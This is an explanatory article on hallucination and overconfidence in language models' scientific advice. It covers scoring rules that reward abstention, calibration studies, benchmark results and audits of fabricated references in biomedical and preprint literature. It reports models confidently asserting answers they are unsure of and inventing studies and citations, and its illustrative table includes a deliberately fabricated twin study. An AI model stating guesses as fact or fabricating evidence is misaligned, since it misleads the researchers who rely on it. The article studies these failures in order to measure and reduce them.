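# Hallucination and overconfidence in scientific advice from language models

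## What counts as a hallucination when nobody knows the answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and scientists ask them about both published findings and questions that no one has yet answered. Some of the answers contain hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements presented as fact.

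How well a model writes gives little indication of how much it knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to the training text. Spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns, so a model that has processed enough text stops making mistakes in them. An isolated fact, such as a particular pet's birthday, follows no pattern, and a model cannot work it out from other facts. The text also doesn't label statements as true or false. A model can therefore write a clear, grammatical sentence about something it has no information on, and developers often train and score models in ways that favour such a guess over admitting ignorance. Research on human misinformation looks for bias or an attempt to deceive, as *New sources of inaccuracy* points out, but word prediction can produce falsehoods without either.

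### Four replies to one question

About nine in ten people are right-handed, and biologists disagree about why. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the reason. The replies below and the twin study are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A single gene decides which hand a person prefers." | Hallucination | Geneticists have linked many genes to handedness, each with a small effect. |
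| "A 2021 study of 4,200 twins in Lund traced right-handedness to hormones before birth." | Fabrication | The study does not exist. |
| "People are right-handed because the left half of the brain handles language." | Overclaim | The left half does handle language in most people, and it controls the right hand, but this does not show that one causes the other. |
| "Nobody knows. Sharing tools may have favoured a common hand. If so, right-handers should be more numerous where people share one-handed tools." | Speculation | The idea goes beyond the evidence, and the wording makes that plain. |

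A fabrication is a hallucination that invents evidence, such as a paper, a measurement, a derivation or a check that was never made. An overclaim has some support, but the model states it more strongly or more generally than the support allows. A speculation is a proposal that goes beyond the evidence, and the model presents it that way.

A reply's class depends on its wording as much as on its idea. Without "nobody knows" and "may", the reply about tools would present an unfounded claim as fact, which is a hallucination even if tools later prove to be the right explanation. Hormones before birth might influence handedness, but the twin study does not exist, so a reader who believes in it is relying on false evidence.

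### Judging a reply without an answer key

Most measurements of hallucination rely on an answer key, a list of correct answers prepared in advance. One example is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions (the model declined to answer or said it did not know). Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so nearly all of its responses that were not correct were partial answers or abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

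An open question has no accepted answer to check a reply against. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each had gone at least two years without an answer. To assess models' answers, the researchers had to use other models as a rough filter and then ask human experts.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much less accurate a grader is without an answer key. Its 755 questions concerned perovskite solar cells, which are named after the crystal structure of their light-absorbing layer, and a computer could calculate every answer from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote 4,530 replies under various conditions, and 20.4% of them were right. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the replies. With the key,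 its verdict matched the calculated truth 99.4% of the time. With only the question and the reply, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong replies and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. Giving it passages from the scientific literature hardly helped, because eight excerpts cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices.

Without an answer key, a reader has to consider what evidence supports the reply, whether that evidence exists, whether the wording marks a guess as a guess, and what observation would count against the reply. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked for something similar in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). He held that nobody should accept a hypothesis that yields no verifiable predictions unless it is marked as merely a convenient way of thinking. The reply about shared tools does yield a prediction, which someone could check by counting.

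### Calibration

Highfield (2026) remarks in *How Science Works* that a weather forecast comes with probabilities and an experimental result with error bars. A model's prose usually has neither, though a user can ask for a number. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model that assigns a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time.

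Suppose a model makes 100 statements at 90% confidence, and 60 of them are true. The lower row of the table shows the same 100 statements at 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Number true if calibrated | Number actually true | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 points | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a true statement and 0.81 for a false one, so the 40 false statements account for nearly all of the score.

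Perfect calibration can still be of little use. If a model gives each of 100 statements 60% confidence and 60 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user cannot tell from its confidence which statements are true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats discrimination, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, as a separate requirement.

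Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that their average confidence was 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks. For predictions of a person's age at death to within one year, they stated a 34.2% chance of success, but the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest tasks they were underconfident. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that stated confidence is itself generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do.

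That seems too strong for the better models of early 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it gave its answer a higher probability. Fifty of the questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, models mostly fell back to 25%, the level of chance with four options. But it is often less obvious that a model can't know the answer to a research question, because there is usually plenty of published argument for it to draw on. Nobody can measure calibration on open questions until the answers arrive. Until then researchers must extrapolate from questions with known answers, and if overconfidence grows with difficulty, this will tend to make the models look better calibrated than they are.

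### When a doubtful idea is worth checking

A suggestion can be worth having even though it is probably false. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, separates the question of which hypothesis to accept from the question of which to pursue, and builds a family of decision models for pursuit on Peirce's writings. In its simplest form, the rule is that a check is worth making when

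*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is right, *V* is its value if right and *C* is the cost of the check. Take a suggestion with a 5% chance of saving a laboratory 100 hours. Its expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours. A check that takes 2 hours is worth making, and one that takes 20 hours is not, although the suggestion is the same in both cases and is wrong 19 times out of 20.

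The weak point is *p*, which is usually a guess. Peirce also distrusted such estimates, and advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days to check before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one looks a good deal less likely. But the rule can work with a somewhat vague estimate. With 100 hours at stake, a 2-hour check is worthwhile at any chance above 2% and a 20-hour check at any chance above 20%, so the researcher only has to judge whether the chance is above the threshold. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* considers a similar way of evaluating experiments, weighing the expected gain in knowledge against cost and feasibility.

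Fabrication does harm by distorting the researcher's estimate of *p*, which plain speculation leaves unchanged. If an invented study leads the researcher to put the chance at 50% when it is really 5%, the 20-hour check appears to return 50 hours when it actually returns 5.

*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) argues that efforts to suppress hallucination may also suppress unusual combinations of ideas. Its experiment used 180 runs on two problems, desalination and parliamentary deadlock, to compare direct requests for ideas with systems in which models criticised and filtered the ideas first. Direct requests did poorly on most measures, but the most elaborate system showed no general advantage over a model that revised its own work. A model rated the feasibility of the ideas, so the scores are weak evidence of whether any of them would succeed. The paper concludes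 that speculative output gains value only with constraint and evaluation, which supports letting models speculate under those conditions but gives little support to hallucination itself.

### Screening a hundred ideas

Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while verifying them takes a lot of resources. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he noted that getting rid of a single hypothesis may take the life's work of several able people. A language model can propose a hundred more in an afternoon.

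Suppose that 10 of those hundred ideas are good. This 10% is the base rate, the share of true or useful items in the pool before any checks. Suppose also that each good idea would save 100 hours and that a proper check takes 20. Checking a random idea would then save 10 hours on average but take 20, so the researcher needs a quick reader, human or machine, to filter the ideas first.

Any such reader will make mistakes, and the error rates that Han and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how many. Those rates come from numerical answers about solar cells and might be higher or lower for research ideas. A reader as good as Claude Opus 5.5 without the key would keep about 7 of the 10 good ideas and let through 11.1% of the 90 bad ones, or 10. The table compares this with the other possibilities.

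| Reader | Good ideas kept, of 10 | Bad ideas kept, of 90 | Good share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B, no key | 6 | 41 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no key | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with key | 10 | 0 | 99% |

Even if a reader rejects eight of every nine bad ideas, most of the ideas it passes will be bad because there were so many bad ones to begin with. The screening is still worthwhile, since properly checking the 17 survivors would take 340 hours and save about 700. With Qwen3-14B as the reader, the researcher would spend about 940 hours to save 590.

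A second reading by the same model would remove fewer bad ideas than one whose errors were independent of the first, which would cut the 10 survivors to about one. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 replies again without the key, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same. The style of a reply also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that Qwen3-14B had drawn from a database query, and at that rate 42 of the 90 bad ideas would survive.

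Nie and colleagues got worse results on real open questions than the 41% in the example. Their automatic filter passed 144 answers from 2025 models. Human reviewers were able to check 91 of these and found 10 correct, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the filter had missed.

How long the remaining human work takes depends heavily on the subject. Looking up a reference takes minutes, but checking a proof can take an expert days, and testing a biological hypothesis can take a laboratory months. The cases below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest to check.

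## Why models guess, and scoring rules that reward saying "I don't know"

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Their paper, the technical work behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, tries to explain why the model gave a date instead of writing "I don't know". The reason is partly how models learn from text and partly how developers test them.

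### Errors from pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Developers then adjust it in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce hallucination. The paper proves that pretraining would produce errors even if every statement in the text were true. The proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

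Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half come at random from a list of *N* possible errors. A pretrained model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. It "accepts" a statement if that probability is above 1/*N*. It can then go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts a share *f* of the errors. Each of these *f* × *N* errors has a probability above 1/*N*, so together they make up at least *f* of what the model writes.
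- It rejects a share *g* of the true statements. If the model has matched the statistics of the text, about *g* of what it writes will also be low-probability statements. There are far more possible errors than truths, so nearly all of that output is false.

At least about *f* + *g* of the model's output is therefore false. On a test that is half true and half false, its rate of mistakes is (*f* + *g*)/2. This gives the paper's main result:

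error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct, and it gets half of these judgements wrong. When asked for the birthday itself, it will nearly always write a wrong date, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The paper estimates how many facts are like this using a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The same may be true of much of science, since a melting point or a sample size often appears in a single paper.

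Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Reasoning can fix this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the training text.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its output would not match the statistics of ordinary text.

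The theory needs a definition of truth, which makes it awkward to apply to research. In a 2024 version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact was a statement that the source of the training text could produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia. Every new scientific idea would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper drops that restriction and divides statements into valid ones and errors, but nobody yet knows which answers to an open question are valid.

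### Tests that give a blank the same zero as a mistake

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. The tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know." Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 right by luck and scores 64. It ranks higher despite making 36 false statements, and developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose it.

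OpenAI's paper therefore recommends changing the main tests rather than adding separate hallucination tests, which the main tests would outweigh. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper does not train a model under a different scoring rule to measure how much the scoring matters.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed rule keeps one point for a right answer and zero for a blank, and subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Here *t* is a confidence threshold, which the test states in its instructions. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

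*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and a blank scores 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering beats a blank when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold *t*, and abstain otherwise.

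The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point when *t* = 0.5 and 0.75/0.25 = 3 points when *t* = 0.75. The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The table shows the expected score from answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

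Without a penalty, even the 30% guess is worth making. At *t* = 0.75, only the 80% answer is.

India's engineering entrance exam uses penalties of this kind, and the American SAT once did. The paper adds a statement of the threshold to each question's instructions. Without it, a model can't adjust how readily it answers to suit the penalty, and either a cautious model or a bold one could be right, depending on the penalty. An examiner can also repeat the test at several thresholds to see whether the model changes which questions it answers.

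### How models do when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall behind the hallucination rates in the previous section, has a penalty of one point, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, software and science. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. Models have no access to search. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is

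100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partial answers and abstentions add nothing. A score of 0 can mean that a model was right as often as it was wrong, or that it never answered.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the most right answers, but 81% of its remaining responses were wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 got slightly fewer right and came first with a score of 4.8. The table shows the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the score the same answers would have earned with a penalty of 3.

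| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 of the test | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

A model told about the larger penalty should abstain more, so the last column understates performance under that penalty. The progress is still large, and it is unlikely to come from easier questions, because in version 1.1 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

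Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with a score of 40, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the improvement mainly to higher accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, the next version, got more questions right but also answered more of those it did not know, and the two changes cancelled out. Wrong answers rose from 63.6% to 72.6% of the responses that were not correct. Anthropic describes the same pattern in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and behaviour. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

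Fable 5.2 still guesses often. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to more than half of those. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, but neither had one of the three highest net scores. Since they gave so few wrong answers, missing the top three means they got at most about two thirds of the questions right. They may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, or they may have withheld answers that would have been correct. The hallucination rate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

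A low hallucination rate is therefore a poor reason on its own to choose a model. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score at the time, at 44.

### How many right answers abstention loses

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when it is probably wrong, but the model must also be able to tell when that is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models are often too poor at this for abstention to work well. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also removes 52% of the right ones, so the user would get 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75.

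The loss depends on the model's discrimination, commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The simulation used 0.71, and the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed mostly ranged from 0.70 to 0.85.

| Discrimination | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
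|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

Those published results come largely from older models such as GPT-4, so the loss may be smaller now. But the two Fable updates fit the argument that developers have found it easier to add knowledge to a model than to improve how well it detects gaps in its knowledge.

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should express its doubt instead of either answering without qualification or declining to answer. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Hedging would keep the 75 right answers, provided the hedges vary with the model's confidence in each answer.

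One objection is that users prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest. Another is that models may already contain a clear internal signal of what is true, which better methods could extract. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for rare facts, but accept that it is worth looking for. Their proposal does not catch a wrong answer that a model would give every time, because the model's confidence is high and a hedge that matched it would express no doubt.

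### Applying the rule to free-form advice

Unlike a birthday, which is either right or wrong, scientific advice usually comes in paragraphs, some of which are partly right. OpenAI's paper counts a long reply as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but acknowledges that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods.

If a reply makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With *t* = 0.75, the model should withhold the entire reply, even though it would contain only 0.4 mistakes on average.

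Scoring each claim separately avoids this, because every claim clears the threshold. But someone has to divide the reply into claims and check them, and people disagree about both steps. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) gave 958 claims from model-written paragraphs to pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant fields. The pairs agreed 77% of the time on whether a claim was worth checking and 72% of the time on whether the evidence supported it, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement. A model could also gain points by padding its advice with obvious truths. Experts can instead grade a long answer as a whole, as they do in First Proof, a mathematics test with negative scoring.

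Long shots that are worth checking are a harder problem. A model that abstained below 75% confidence would never make the suggestion in the previous section, which had a 5% chance of saving 100 hours. The penalty is better suited to the factual statements in a piece of advice, such as what an earlier study found, than to the proposal itself.

When a model proposes a long shot, it makes more sense to reward an accurate statement of the odds, as the Brier score does. If one in twenty of a model's long shots succeeds, giving each a 5% chance earns an average score of about 0.05, where lower is better. Giving each a 90% chance earns 0.77. The model can make the same suggestions either way, but it scores better when it states the odds accurately.

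Such scores can be calculated only once the correct answers are known, but a user can apply a threshold right away by asking the model to state as fact only what it is more than 90% sure of and to mark everything else as a guess. This helps only if the model's wording matches its confidence.

### Whether wording follows internal confidence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this in seven open models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025. They used five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning, with about 750 to 1,000 problems in each. For each step of a model's written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the model's internal confidence on the same scale in three ways:

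- how strongly the model favoured a few likely words over the alternatives;
- a running estimate that combined word probabilities with the model's internal activity in earlier steps;
- how often the model produced a consistent step when it restarted from the same point ten times.

A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the confidence its wording expresses and the model's internal confidence. If the wording rates 0.9 and the internal confidence is 0.6, the step scores 0.7. DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, the two models the paper reports most fully, had overall scores between about 0.65 and 0.79.

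DeepSeek-R1-8B was overconfident internally as well as in its wording. It got 63% of olympiad mathematics problems right but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Its wording was only slightly less decisive on the exam, at 0.68 compared with 0.83 on the olympiad problems. Its average internal confidence on the exam was also high, between 0.65 and 0.73 depending on how it was measured, so making its wording match that confidence would have done little to reduce the overconfidence.

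Training a model to reason at length worsened the match between how decisive its reasoning sounded and its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, as the model wrote more self-questioning and correction, while the running estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. A scientist reading a model's reasoning should therefore be careful about treating "wait, let me check" as a sign of doubt. The study rated the reasoning rather than the final reply, which may be worded differently.

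Instructions to express confidence honestly made almost no difference to faithfulness, although some of them improved accuracy. The three estimates also disagreed about the same text. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the word-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the restart estimate. Gani and colleagues show that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a model's internal confidence. This complicates the argument by Yona and colleagues that matching words to internal confidence should be feasible because that confidence lies inside the model.

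### Extra training on scientific text

Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested whether extra training on scientific papers makes a model more reliable about science. Their 18 models included seven with such training, and they compared these seven with the general models from which they were built. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, and then a list of references. Automatic tools checked the claims against survey papers and, for some models, web pages. The researchers also measured how assertive the wording was and the probability each model assigned to its own words.

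| Median score | General models | Science-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the survey paper | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Claims supported by web pages | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| Assertiveness of wording, from 1 to 6 | 4.837 | 4.869 |
| Internal confidence (closer to 0 is higher) | −0.125 | −0.154 |

The science-trained models were also worse at citing real papers. The researchers conclude that such training makes models less factual, less confident internally and more assertive in style, probably because they pick up the tone of scientific papers without the knowledge.

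The first of these conclusions has the best support. The score against survey papers fell in six of the seven pairs, although one drop was only 0.001. The result on tone is much weaker. The wording became more assertive in five pairs, but a difference of 0.03 on a six-point scale is too small for a reader to notice. Internal confidence fell in four pairs and rose in three. The automatic checks were also rough. The survey-paper tool agreed with human annotators 61% of the time, and the web tool 69%.

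All seven science-trained models were built on open models from 2023 to 2025, with varying training methods. OpenScholar, which can search the literature, did slightly better than its base model on the web check. The results are a reason not to trust a model merely because its developer calls it scientific, but they provide little evidence about the general models that most researchers now use.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

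Anthropic already asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. This standard is in its constitution of January 2026, which it uses in training the models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the honesty properties that Anthropic assesses, including asserting only what the model holds to be true, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not guessing when confidence is low.

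OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In 2025 it said that it was better to indicate uncertainty than to confidently give information that might be wrong. The October 2026 revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and made honesty and transparency one of five general values.

Neither document sets a number like *t*, and it would be hard to choose one for every use. A chemist who wants ten unusual ideas can accept far more wrong answers than one who is checking a safe dose. Without a number, it is hard to say exactly when a model has broken the rule, but some cases are clear enough. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

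## References to papers that do not exist

*AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that an AI tool inserted a reference to a nonexistent paper into a manuscript by Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University's School of Nursing. Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. He told Bove, "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," but he did not notice the false reference, and the journal asked about it a few weeks after he submitted the paper.

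A reference is one of the easiest parts of scientific advice to check, because it names a single document and public databases list most of the scientific literature. Researchers can therefore count fabricated references in published work as well as in laboratory tests, and two groups did so in 2026.

### An audit of biomedical papers

Topaz's own case led him to examine PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed database. These made up 77% of all the references. The check had four steps:

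1. A program retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. Where the two disagreed, a filter removed cases in which software had misread the reference.
3. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, removed cases in which the authors had merely shortened or garbled a real title.
4. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. A title that did appear counted as a real paper with the wrong identifier.

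The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Based on a blind check of 500 entries by three reviewers, its precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the program missed.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
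| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

False alarms cannot explain this growth. At a constant rate, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period, which is a large part of the 2023 figure but very little of the 2026 figure.

About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, as one would expect if authors accepted suggestions without looking them up. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes cases that look worse. In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references did not exist, though they named real urologists. Another 11 papers, all in one surgical journal, shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references, a pattern typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The audit could not determine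 the cause of the fabrications, as Practical Neurology notes, so the totals include some deliberate fraud as well as AI errors.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other articles, including systematic reviews that inform patient care.

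### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered more subjects in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. They looked up the references by title instead of by identifier.

A search of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched. After the researchers extracted the titles more carefully and searched again, 1.54% remained unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited a work of that name.

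Many of the references that were still unmatched were real but had formatting errors or came from publications that the databases do not cover. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier share as a baseline and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references were invented but does not identify which ones. For example, if 1% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.3% in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3% of references.

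| Source | Main subjects | Papers | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues appear to have scaled the last number up from the sample to the whole archive. Their data ended in August, and they assumed that the trends continued to December to estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

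Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, as in Topaz's audit. They were more common in papers by one author or a small team, and the affected papers tended to have less experienced last authors. Before 2023, these authors had published 62% fewer papers than last authors on comparable arXiv papers, and 73% fewer on SSRN. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others.

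When the author named in an invented reference matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than authors cited in comparable genuine references, so a well-known name is not evidence that a reference is real.

Screening caught only a small share of the nonexistent references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, even though moderators do not systematically check reference lists, but 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication in journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The highest-impact journals did better and the lowest-impact journals did worse, but there was no clear trend in between.

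### Why the two counts differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated. This is about 20 times the rate implied by the count by Topaz and colleagues, who found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate is about 0.013% of references.

The main reason is probably that an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch it only if the reference carried the identifier of some other paper. Invented references without an identifier were among the 23% that they left out. The method of Zhao and colleagues could overestimate hallucination, because it would count anything else that raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as more citations of obscure journals. The link with AI writing makes it unlikely that this explains most of the rise.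 Zhao's estimate is the better guide to the scale of the problem, but a publisher who wants to correct particular papers needs a list like Topaz's.

Both groups found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the months between submission and publication. That does not explain why the rise came at the same time on preprint servers, which post most papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came from newer AI tools that search the web and collect citations by themselves, but they had no record of which tools the authors used.

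### What a database lookup can settle

A reader who gets a reference from a model has three questions to ask about it.

| Question | How to check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Look up its title, authors and identifier | It may be about something else |
| Does it say what the model claims? | Read the relevant passage | The paper may be mistaken |
| Is it sound? | Examine its methods, and look for replications and retractions | Errors that nobody has found yet |

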